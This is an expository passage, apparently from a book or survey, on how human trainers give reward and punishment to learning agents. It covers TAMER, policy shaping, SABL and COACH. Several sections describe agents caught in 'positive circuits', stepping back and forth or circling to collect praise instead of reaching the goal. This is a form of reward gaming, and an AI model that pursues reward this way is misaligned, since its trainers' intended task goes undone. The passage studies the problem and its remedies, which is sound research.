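A trainer can get an agent to return to a wrongly punished action by punishing whatever it does instead. Whether she does so depends on how she tends to give feedback. TAMER assumes that each signal expresses her full judgement of something the agent has just done, but experiments with live trainers show that people often use the feedback buttons differently.

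### Praise, hints and a changing view of the learner

Eighteen people tried to teach the simulated cook Sophie to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. They could not give orders, and they earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the baking Sophie could do alone at the end. Thomaz and Breazeal, working with Guy Hoffman, found that on average 69.8% of a participant's signals were positive.

Knox and Stone point out that 16 of the 18 trainers praised more often than they punished even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was usually at its worst, so Sophie's later improvement doesn't fully explain the praise. They found the same habit among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear 10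 lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

Thomaz and Breazeal suggest two explanations. People may treat the agent as a pupil who needs encouragement, or they may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect. Sophie's algorithm didn't react visibly to a single negative signal, so the trainer could easily think Sophie had ignored it.

A trainer who rarely punishes will rarely discourage an agent from a good action. But once the agent has stopped trying that action, she may be slow to punish the one it takes instead, which can leave it stalled for longer.

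Praise can also come too early. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to show that a message was about it, and the instructions described these messages as feedback. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these messages were about the object Sophie had used last. Many trainers said in interviews that they had been pointing out what Sophie should use next. Such a hint could prolong a stall. Suppose Nexi has stopped in front of the object and the trainer presses +1 to encourage it to set off. TAMER credits the +1 to "stay", which makes the robot even less likely to move.

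The number of signals per action, which averaged 0.77, rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as it went on. Participants said they gave more because they had realised their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond at once. Many also stopped clicking on objects, correctly suspecting that the algorithm didn't use the information. Extra feedback late in training can't directly correct an action that the agent no longer takes.

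*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people taught differently when a robot made errors, whether they had to choose from fixed options or could teach freely. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people decided whether to instruct or evaluate a robot based on its recent performance, its overall progress and how much they trusted it. A trainer who sees her robot stall may therefore want to tell it what to do, which she can't do with two buttons.

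### The same behaviour, scored twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested how consistently people judge the same behaviour. They showed 90 online workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without mentioning the repetition. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

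Workers with two buttons gave the same verdict both times for 76.3% of the clips, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those with the longer scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2%, but came within two points for 77.7%. Between rounds, the average rating also shifted by more than 5% of the scale for 74 of the 90 workers, up for 48 and down for 26. The robot's behaviour was identical in both rounds, so these shifts came entirely from the raters.

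The 76.3% gives a rough idea of how often a right action might receive a mistaken −1. Suppose that every clip has one correct verdict and that a worker misses it with the same probability $e$ each time, independently. The two verdicts then agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

which equals 0.763 when $e$ is about 0.14. In the random walk from the previous section, a greedy learner whose trainer errs that often permanently loses a right action about 16% of the time, if the alternative stays at 0. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the workers changed their standards between rounds and others may have clicked carelessly. It also misses any error that a worker made both times.

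People also disagree about what deserves credit. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 participants scored a robot's attempts at the card game Set, giving each attempt a score from 1 to 10. All of them saw the same attempts. The robot had to pick three of twelve cards so that each of four features, such as colour or shape, was either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Only one combination on each board was correct.

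People agreed about successes, which they scored 9.87 on average. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. The researchers fitted a linear model to each participant's scores and found that nine participants gave partial credit only for how many cards belonged to the solution, seven only for how many features satisfied the rule, and 20 for both. If an attempt had two correct cards but broke the rule on all four features, the group of nine would score it fairly high and the group of seven very low.

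Georgiou and colleagues then used the fitted models to generate feedback for a learning program in simulation. All of these strategies were reasonable, but some trained the program significantly better than others. The participants' knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference.

A scale without negative numbers also leaves the designer to decide where punishment begins. If she puts the zero point at 5.5, the middle of the scale, an average failure counts as −1.3. But a failure that scores one standard deviation above that average counts as about +1.1, which is praise. The same attempt can therefore teach an agent to avoid an action if one trainer scores it and to repeat the action if another does. To address this, Yu and colleagues developed a filter that separates a trainer's scores into positive and negative groups. In their robot task, models trained on the filtered scores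 did better than models trained on two-button feedback.

### Can an agent draw more feedback?

An agent that has stopped trying an action might recover if its trainer paid more attention. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tried to increase trainers' attention by programming an agent to act worse when feedback became scarce. In the study, 79 people in three groups trained agents to play Tetris. One group of 19 had ordinary greedy agents. A second group of 30 had agents that chose worse moves whenever the trainer's recent feedback dropped off. The remaining 30 had agents that also chose worse moves, but in response to the feedback record of someone in the second group, so that the researchers could separate the effect of bad moves from the effect of their timing.

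Across the full sample, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and the greedy agents learned significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines a game, reasoning that an agent that always plays badly can't visibly misbehave. This left 10 trainers with responsive agents, 16 with greedy ones and 10 in the third group. In this subset, the responsive agents received more feedback than the greedy ones, but the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.1). The paper's conclusion that misbehaviour increases feedback is based on this small group, which the researchers selected by how well the training turned out.

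More feedback may not have helped. Knox and colleagues suspect that the agent mostly learned from the bad moves to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, or that the bad moves frustrated the trainers, who then gave worse feedback.

The idea might still help a stalled agent. When the trainer stops giving feedback, a greedy agent keeps doing what it was doing, but an agent using this idea starts to try actions with lower predicted reward, which may include the one it wrongly avoided. With Nexi's four actions, that action would come up fairly soon. In Tetris it might not, because the agent chose from only five places in its ranking of possible moves, from best to worst. The trainer also has to be watching when the action comes up, which is doubtful if she stopped giving feedback out of boredom.

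Making people aware that they are teaching doesn't seem to change much. In a second Tetris experiment, 27 people knew that the agent was learning from them and 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. Knox and colleagues found no significant difference in the amount of feedback or in how well the agents learned, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one for both measures.

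An agent can also give its trainer information without playing worse. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) added a bar graph to the Tetris screen and let 51 people train their agents as often as they liked for a week. One version showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and another showed how uncertain the agent was about its moves. The percentages in the table are increases over the group without a graph.

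| Graph | Trainers | Signals given | Pieces placed during training | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | +165% | +565% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | +390% | +274% | 645.1 |

Both graphs significantly increased the total amount of feedback people gave. The differences in final performance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 and 0.24), though the paper's summary presents the gain from the performance graph as a finding. The table also shows that people with the performance graph gave about 60% less feedback per piece than those without a graph. They gave more in total because they trained for much longer.

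Li and colleagues think trainers try to improve whatever measure the screen shows. Those who saw the uncertainty graph tried to shrink its bars, and gave a lot of feedback in board positions that were probably of little use for learning.

The uncertainty graph could also mislead the trainer of a stalled agent. The program calculated uncertainty from the distance between the current state and the three nearest states in which the agent had received feedback, whichever action the feedback was for. Suppose Nexi has received many signals for standing still and turning in front of the object, but none for driving forward there. The uncertainty bar would be low, although the robot knows almost nothing about the action it should take. A graph that counted recent feedback separately for each action would show that driving forward had received none. The performance graph would show that the agent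 had stopped improving, but not why.

### When praise keeps an agent from its goal

Praise can also stop an agent from doing its task. The robot that steps back and forth in front of its trainer instead of arriving is in a *positive circuit*, a route that returns to its starting point and earns positive reward in total on each lap. A trainer might try to prevent this by punishing backward steps and giving a large reward for arriving. Suppose that a step toward the goal earns +1, a step back earns −0.5, and arriving earns +10 and ends the round. The robot is one step from the goal. If it steps back and forth for ever, it earns

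$$\frac{-0.5+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the circuit is worth about 2.1, so the robot takes the final reward of 10 and arrives. At 0.99 it is worth 24.6, and the robot never arrives. To make arriving the better choice, the trainer would have to punish each backward step with more than about 0.79 or raise the final reward above 24.6. At a discount factor of 1, no final reward is large enough, because repeating a circuit with any positive total earns unlimited reward.

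To find out how often real trainers create such circuits, Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. For this they built VI-TAMER, an algorithm that learns a reward model as TAMER does but then plans ahead with it. It updates its estimate of every square's long-term value about 40 times between moves. It therefore acts almost optimally for the reward it currently predicts, so poor planning is probably not the reason if it fails to find the water.

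The first experiment had 42 trainers after exclusions, divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Agents reached the water less often at higher discount factors. Of the 42 reward models, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit. (The paper elsewhere gives 86.6%, but no whole number out of 42 produces that figure.) Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created a positive circuit. The circuits did no harm at a discount factor of 0.

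Knox and Stone also took models of the reward given by 19 earlier mountain car trainers and had a program maximise the predicted reward. With a discount factor of 1, the program performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, failing to get the car to the top in the time allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, it did so under 18 of them. Under every model, the program nevertheless collected more predicted reward per attempt with a discount factor of 1 than with a discount factor of 0.

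In the grid experiment, the preference for praise also varied with the discount factor. At 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." In this task an agent will learn the shortest route from punishment alone, because reaching the water is the quickest way to end the punishment. This would not work once Knox and Stone added a pit that also ended the round and was closer to the start than the water, because an agent that received only punishment would have done best to jump into the pit.

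#### Removing the end of the task

In the next experiment, reaching the water no longer ended the task. The robot returned to the start and could keep earning reward, which makes the task *continuing*. If the start in the earlier example is three steps from the goal, a robot that keeps reaching the goal earns +10, +1 and +1 on every lap, counting from the square next to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 403 from that square, compared with 24.6 for stepping back and forth.

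Ending the task had in effect penalised success, because the robot could receive no more praise afterwards. In a continuing task, a trainer who is too generous by the same amount $c$ at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

With 107 trainers after exclusions, the agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. Agents in that group also seemed to learn where the goal was, not only which moves led to it. Of its 19 successful agents, 18 could find the water from all ten squares off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked the route, nine found a way round, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Some of this advantage may come from differences in the squares the agents had visited during training.

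VI-TAMER can update every square because there are only 30. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on the states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone tested a version that did this on the continuing task, and it took a median of 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They think praise caused the delay. All values started at 0, and praise raised the values of squares near the robot above those of squares it had never visited. The robot therefore stayed where it was, and the trainer could not give feedback near the water.

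#### Two stalls that need different remedies

This last failure resembles a stall caused by punishment, since in both cases the agent's own behaviour prevents it from getting the feedback it needs. Punishment causes a stall by making a good action look worse than it is, whereas here praise makes familiar places look better than unfamiliar ones that still have their starting value of 0. Knox and Stone suggest that an agent might avoid this second problem if it started from an estimate of the trainer's average reward instead of 0, but they didn't test this.

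A true positive circuit can occur even when no feedback is missing. The agent may predict every reward correctly and still go round in circles because circling earns more reward, and more feedback of the same kind only confirms this. To discourage circling, the designer can lower the discount factor or make the task continuing, but neither change would help with a wrongly punished action. Nexi already had a discount factor of 0 and could still undervalue driving forward. In both cases, the trainer can punish what the agent does instead of the desired action, which makes a circuit less rewarding and brings an avoided action closer to the top of the ranking.

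### Reward as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, argue that trainers use reward to tell the learner which actions are right, and don't think of it as something the learner will try to collect. This would explain why people create positive circuits so readily. When parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet, they may want him to conclude that using the toilet is correct. On the traditional view, which comes from research on conditioning, they want him to use the toilet because it gets him candy.

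The two views often predict the same feedback, but they can be told apart using positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn more reward than punishment. Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step. A dog that takes the biscuits as a sign of what is right will walk into the house, while one that wants as many biscuits as possible will turn back and walk the same stretch again. An owner who wanted to reinforce the behaviour should avoid rewarding the steps this way, or stop once the dog exploited it. She could also punish the steps back enough to cancel the gain.

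Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments based on this idea. In the first, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a dog programmed to improve over time, to see whether they would phase out rewards for intermediate steps. The third used real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward while others treated it as a signal about the correct action. In all three, people strongly tended to give feedback that worked as a message but created positive circuits. An earlier conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), reached the same conclusion from two experiments, one with isolated actions and one with a learner that changed over time.

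The third set is the most informative because someone who rates isolated actions may not notice that her rewards add up to a loop, but she is much more likely to notice when the dog runs back and forth in front of her. People can still adapt, though. Many of Knox and Stone's trainers switched to punishment when their agents gave weight to rewards far in the future, as one would expect from people trying to change an agent's incentives.

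Other studies support the communicative view. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, teachers guided inexperienced learners to a choice using only praise and criticism, and they also tended to structure their feedback as communication.

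TAMER's myopia fits this way of teaching quite well, because an agent that ignores future reward has no reason to go back for more of it. But the agent still treats the signal as an amount to predict, and spreads it to other states according to their distance. When the trainer presses −1 as Nexi drives forward with the object behind it, she may mean "not while it's behind you". The robot receives only the number, which doesn't show that driving forward is still right once the object is in front.

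## Learning rules that read a punishment differently

TAMER treats a −1 as an amount to predict, but other learning rules interpret the trainer's feedback differently. Policy shaping treats it as a "right" or "wrong" label that may be mistaken. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) assumes the trainer has a particular habit of giving feedback, so even her silence can be informative. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) treats feedback as a comparison with what the agent usually does. Each rule changes what happens to an action after an early punishment, but the experiments with them measured learning speed and success, not how often an agent stalled.

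### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each label is correct with a fixed probability $C$. If $D$ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a state, the probability that the action is right there is

$$\frac{C^{D}}{C^{D}+(1-C)^{D}}$$

With $C=0.8$, one disapproval gives a probability of 0.2 and one approval gives 0.8. One of each, in either order, gives 0.5, the same as no feedback.

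The 0.2 is not yet the chance that the agent will take the action. For that, Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one right action, and make the probability of taking action $a$ proportional to

$$C^{D_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{b\neq a}D_b}$$

If Nexi used this rule and had received a single −1, for driving forward, it would drive forward on 7.7% of its next visits to the same state and take each of the other three actions on 30.8%. On average, it would take 13 visits to retry the punished action. After two disapprovals the average wait is 49 visits, and after three it is 193. The probability of the action never reaches zero, but after a few mistaken punishments in a row, the wait can easily be longer than a training session.

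The wait gets even longer if the trainer praises the alternative. Suppose there are only two actions, the right one has received one mistaken −1, and the trainer gives a +1 each time the robot takes the other. Each +1 cuts the odds of a retry by another factor of four. The chance of a retry is 20% on the next visit, then 5.9%, then 1.5%. It shrinks so fast that the robot has about a 74% chance of never trying the right action again. So sampling by probability removes the permanent stall only if the trainer doesn't keep praising the alternative.

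A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect turns them back into values. The objection is right about the count, but the protection against a stall comes from how the agent uses the count. A greedy agent with the same counts would drop the action after one −1.

The agents in the paper had a second protection because they also learned from a programmed reward, and multiplied the policy from the feedback by the policy from that reward. A game-playing agent can so rediscover a wrongly punished move through the game's score, but a robot like Nexi has no score to learn from.

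Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, with a simulated teacher. They compared it with three methods that convert labels into rewards, and scored each by how much reward it added over 300 games to what the same learner collected without feedback. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man* and 0.45 in *Frogger*, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of the other methods. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still led in *Frogger* (0.22 against 0.09) but not in *Pac-Man* (0.13 against 0.25). With a teacher who was right only 55% of the time, it did about as well as having no teacher, while one of the other methods fell to −2.87 in *Pac-Man*. (The paper's table swaps the settings of two cases, so this last comparison follows its text.)

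Policy shaping had an advantage here because the researchers gave it the teacher's true accuracy. They also tried wrong estimates with a teacher who was right 80% of the time. An estimate of 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless, while an estimate of 1.0 made learning faster in both games. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of the true value, though they warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy. Overestimating is dangerous when the teacher wrongly punishes an action. At $C=0.99$, one disapproval leaves a 1% probability that the action is right. At $C=1$ it leaves none, so the learner avoids the action completely, which the method would otherwise prevent.

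In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers and set $C$ to 0.7. The volunteers judged videos of *Pac-Man* games, and a learner then played 1,000 games using their labels. It averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher, and 426 and 354 without a teacher. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and labelled every departure from it as wrong, including good moves. The researchers think the volunteers did better because they accepted several ways to win.

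These results show that policy shaping can use ordinary people's judgements. But the volunteers had finished before the learner started, so nobody could press −1 in response to what the learner was avoiding. The results therefore don't show how policy shaping handles a stall during live training.

The basic method also keeps a separate count for every state, so a punishment cannot spread to states where the action is right. A learner that generalises across states loses this protection. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz used a neural network to generalise and tested it only in simulation.

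### SABL and the meaning of silence

A trainer who says nothing while Nexi stands still may be satisfied, or she may be someone who never bothers to punish. TAMER and policy shaping have no way to tell these cases apart. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built SABL to do so. In their model the trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

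$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

after a right action, and

$$\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

after a wrong one. SABL looks for the policy $\lambda$ that makes everything the trainer has done so far most probable:

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\max_\lambda \prod_t p(f_t \mid o_t,a_t,\lambda)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is what it did, and $f_t$ is praise, punishment or silence.

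The table uses the values that Loftin and colleagues chose for three kinds of trainer, with an error rate of 5%.

| Trainer | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Effect of one silence on the odds that the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | None |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | Divides them by 6.1 |
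| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | Multiplies them by 6.1 |

Silence from a trainer who mostly punishes is therefore fairly strong approval. A −1 divides the odds that the action is right by 19, whatever the trainer's habit. If she punishes a right action by mistake and then says nothing the next two times the agent takes it, the two silences together multiply the odds by about 38, which outweighs the punishment.

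But the agent has to take the action again first, and SABL doesn't ensure that. Suppose Nexi always takes the action it rates most likely to be right, and has just received a mistaken −1 for driving forward. With a trainer who mostly praises, each silence is evidence against the action Nexi takes instead. Two silences lower an alternative's odds by a factor of 38, which puts it below driving forward. Nexi has three alternatives, so after six silent steps in the same state it drives forward again, whereas under TAMER silence couldn't end the stall.

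With a trainer who mostly punishes, the same silence has the opposite effect. One silent step while Nexi stands still multiplies the odds that standing still is right by six, and further silence strengthens the mistake. If the trainer is silent because she's bored, the robot will still become confident that it is doing what she wants.

Such trainers seem to be rare. Loftin and colleagues counted 125 cases in which the trainer mostly praised, 93 in which they did both, 6 in which they mostly punished and 3 in which they seldom did either. (The cases total 227 but only 169 people took part, so each case is probably a training session.) In most cases, then, silence was more likely after a mistake than after a correct action.

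The results of Cederborg and colleagues, whose volunteers were silent 30% of the time, suggest the opposite. The learner did better when it treated silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that *Pac-Man* would take silence to mean it could have done better. This was partly because the videos showed much better play than random moves. Labelling every move in them "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", so a learner gained from treating silence as approval whether or not the volunteers meant it that way.

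#### Inferring the trainer's habit

Because a designer rarely knows the trainer's habit in advance, Loftin and colleagues also built Inferring SABL (I-SABL), which treats $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as unknown and looks for the policy that best explains the feedback across all their possible values. If explicit feedback has made the right response to one situation clear, I-SABL can use the pattern of the trainer's silences there to infer what silence means in other situations.

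The researchers tested both versions online. People trained a virtual dog, which could run in four directions, to run toward rats that came from 12 places around a field. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. A learner that ignored silence, as TAMER often does, did so in 17%, and one that counted silence as a reward of 0 did so in 19%. In the second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Because SABL's own success rate differed so much between the studies, their results can't be compared directly. The second study used only dog trainers, while the first also included university students.

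A wrong assumption about silence can be worse than ignoring it. In a simulated 15-by-15 grid world, SABL needed 65 steps to identify what a mostly praising trainer wanted when it was given her habit, and 153 when it was set up for a trainer who praised and punished equally. When it was set up for one who mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated her silence after every mistake as approval. I-SABL needed 69 steps without being given her habit. With a simulated trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed 76 steps but only about 15 explicit signals, since most of the information came from silence.

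I-SABL assumes that the trainer's feedback habits are the same in every state and throughout the session, as Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*. A trainer who punishes at first and then loses interest violates this assumption. In their study, 30 online workers taught a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a chair to another room, and succeeded in 90% of tasks. Success fell to 78% when the dog took small, fast steps.

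In these larger tasks, SABL chooses among possible goals instead of learning each state separately, which changes how a punishment in one state affects its behaviour in others. Suppose Nexi considers only two behaviours, "go to" and magnetic control, and thinks them equally likely. When the object is behind the robot, magnetic control requires driving forward and "go to" forbids it. A −1 for driving forward in that position raises the probability of "go to" to 95%, which also makes it more likely that driving forward is right when the object is in front. The punishment that could have stalled a TAMER agent therefore encourages the correct action. This works only if the designer has listed the behaviour the trainer wants. Otherwise, the agent will settle on whichever listed behaviour best fits her feedback.

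### COACH and policy-dependent feedback

Policy shaping and SABL both assume that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption in the virtual-dog experiment mentioned earlier. People watched a dog walk to a goal three times and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The third walk was the same for everyone, a mediocre one that avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour. People rated its first step +9.8 on average if they had seen the dog do worse on the first two walks, −18.3 if they had seen it take the same detour, and −10.8 if they had seen it do better. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action.

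COACH models such feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behaviour under the policy π:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always takes the worst one, so it deserves praise. Its advantage falls to about −5 once the agent nearly always takes the best one, and it then deserves punishment. By this standard, a trainer is being consistent when they first praise Nexi for standing still and later punish it for the same thing.

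The advantage only approximates the feedback people gave. If a dog always takes the same detour, the first step of that detour has an advantage of exactly 0, so people who had seen no change in the dog's behaviour should have given neutral feedback. Their average of −18.3 was the most negative of the three groups, though not significantly different from the average of the group whose dog had got worse.

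#### The update

COACH has no reward model. It stores adjustable numbers θ that determine the probability π(s,a) of taking each action, and the trainer's signal $f$ changes them directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. In the simplest version, each action has a single number θ, and the action's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta}$.

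A trainer who is too strict by the same amount for every action in a state does no harm on average. If she presses −1 for all four of Nexi's actions while they are equally likely, each punishment makes one action less likely and the other three more likely, and over many presses the changes cancel out. This matters early in training, when she may dislike nearly everything Nexi does.

The table compares how mistaken punishments affect one of four actions that started out equally likely. It uses the step size of 0.05 from MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation. For policy shaping, it uses a $C$ of 0.8 and no programmed reward.

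| Punishments in a row | Chance of taking the action next time, policy shaping | Chance of taking the action next time, COACH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20.5% |

A greedy TAMER agent with three unjudged alternatives would stop choosing an action after the first punishment. COACH hardly reacts to a single punishment, so a mistaken one barely stalls it, but it also learns little from a correct one. Bringing the probability of the punished action below 5% takes about 32 punishments under COACH and two under policy shaping. A larger step size reduces the number COACH needs, but also makes each mistaken punishment do more harm.

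Praising the alternative also suppresses the neglected action more slowly under COACH than under policy shaping. Each +1 for an action the agent already takes most of the time changes that action's probability very little. With two actions and the same step size, the agent would still take the neglected action about one time in ten after 100 praises for the alternative. Under policy shaping, the chance of taking it is below one in a thousand after four praises.

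#### Comparison with TAMER and Q-learning

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises long-term reward. In their simulation, the agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid without entering a row of bad squares. A program gave feedback in three styles, and they ran each combination of algorithm and style 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
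|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on bad squares, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Verdict on each action: +1 if right, with the same +5 and −1 | Failed, because it went round in circles for praise | Good, slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement: the action's advantage over the current policy | Poor for a long time; 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, then close to COACH in the median run; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

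TAMER therefore did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, which judges each action the same way throughout training. COACH did only slightly worse than TAMER with that feedback and much better when feedback depended on the policy. The evidence doesn't establish that the 29% were stalled agents. The researchers don't report which actions those agents avoided, and 20% of the agents' choices were exploratory, so they had chances to return to an avoided action. This test also used a simplified TAMER that added up all the feedback for each action, whereas the original moves its prediction toward the latest label. Feedback that shrinks as the agent improves would affect the two versions differently.

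The improvement feedback was also more exact than a person's could be, because the program calculated it from the agent's true policy, which a live trainer can only estimate by watching. With a live trainer on the TurtleBot, COACH still learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the two that TAMER failed to learn. For ordinary signals, the robot version applied feedback to the action from about 0.2 seconds before the press and, with decreasing strength, to earlier actions. An action a second earlier still received about a fifth of the effect, so a −1 could also discourage correct behaviour that came just before the mistake.

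MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the trainer's feedback is the advantage, a reward or a judgement of the policy. They prove that their variant, episodic COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks.

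### Later evidence from live trainers

Few studies directly compare these rules using ordinary trainers. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that it is unclear how COACH compares with other versions of TAMER. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that the two methods are hard to compare fairly, because they expect different kinds of feedback and nobody has established which kind people prefer to give.

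A later study, *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), compared policy shaping with a method that takes instructions. In it, 24 people trained two agents to rescue someone from a building with a radiation leak. One agent used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other followed spoken directions such as "left", kept going that way for a while, and went the same way whenever it returned to the place where it had received the direction. People gave both agents about the same number of inputs, but the agent that took directions needed less training time and earned more reward. The participants also found it less frustrating and more intelligent.

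The comparison favours directions partly because they contain more information, since "left" identifies the correct action while "bad" rules out only one of four. But Krening and Feigh mention that people become frustrated when an agent follows advice only with some probability, because it seems to be ignoring them. A learner that keeps sampling punished actions has the same problem. A trainer who rightly punished Nexi for driving forward will see it drive forward again and may well conclude that her −1 had no effect.

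## Negative feedback when the learner is a neural network

Nexi's state consisted of two numbers, so its designers could decide how close two states were. A robot that acts on camera images has tens of thousands of inputs, and nobody can define a useful distance between two pictures by hand. Designers use a neural network that learns its own features from examples, so they no longer control how far a punishment spreads.

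For small updates, feedback spreads through a network with weights θ by roughly the same rule as in a linear model:

$$\Delta\hat{R}_H(y)\approx\alpha\,\big(h-\hat{R}_H(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\hat{R}_H(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\hat{R}_H(y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\hat{R}_H(x)$ gives how much the prediction at $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and the product of the gradients at two situations replaces the overlap between their features. This product depends on the current weights, which change with every press, so feedback on one situation may hardly affect the prediction for another at the start of a session but affect it strongly ten minutes later.

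Feedback on one action can also change the predicted reward for another. Suppose a tiny network has one hidden unit with the value 1, which it multiplies by 0.5 to predict the reward for driving forward and by 0.4 to predict the reward for staying. The trainer presses −1 for driving forward, and the step size is 0.1. The update lowers both the hidden unit's value and the multiplier for driving forward. The prediction for driving forward drops from 0.5 to 0.32, and the prediction for staying drops from 0.4 to 0.37, although the trainer gave no feedback on staying. If the multiplier for staying had been −0.4, the same press would have raised that prediction from −0.4 to −0.37. Earlier feedback and the random starting weights determine the multipliers, so they also determine whether later feedback on one action raises or lowers the prediction for the other.

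This makes a stall harder to predict. When the trainer punished Nexi for driving forward, an unjudged action such as "stay" kept its prediction of 0. In a network, the same −1 might lower the predictions for every action and leave their ranking unchanged, or it might raise the prediction for the action that competes with driving forward. Early in training, the −1 can change predictions in every state because the network has few other labels to constrain them.

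### Deep TAMER

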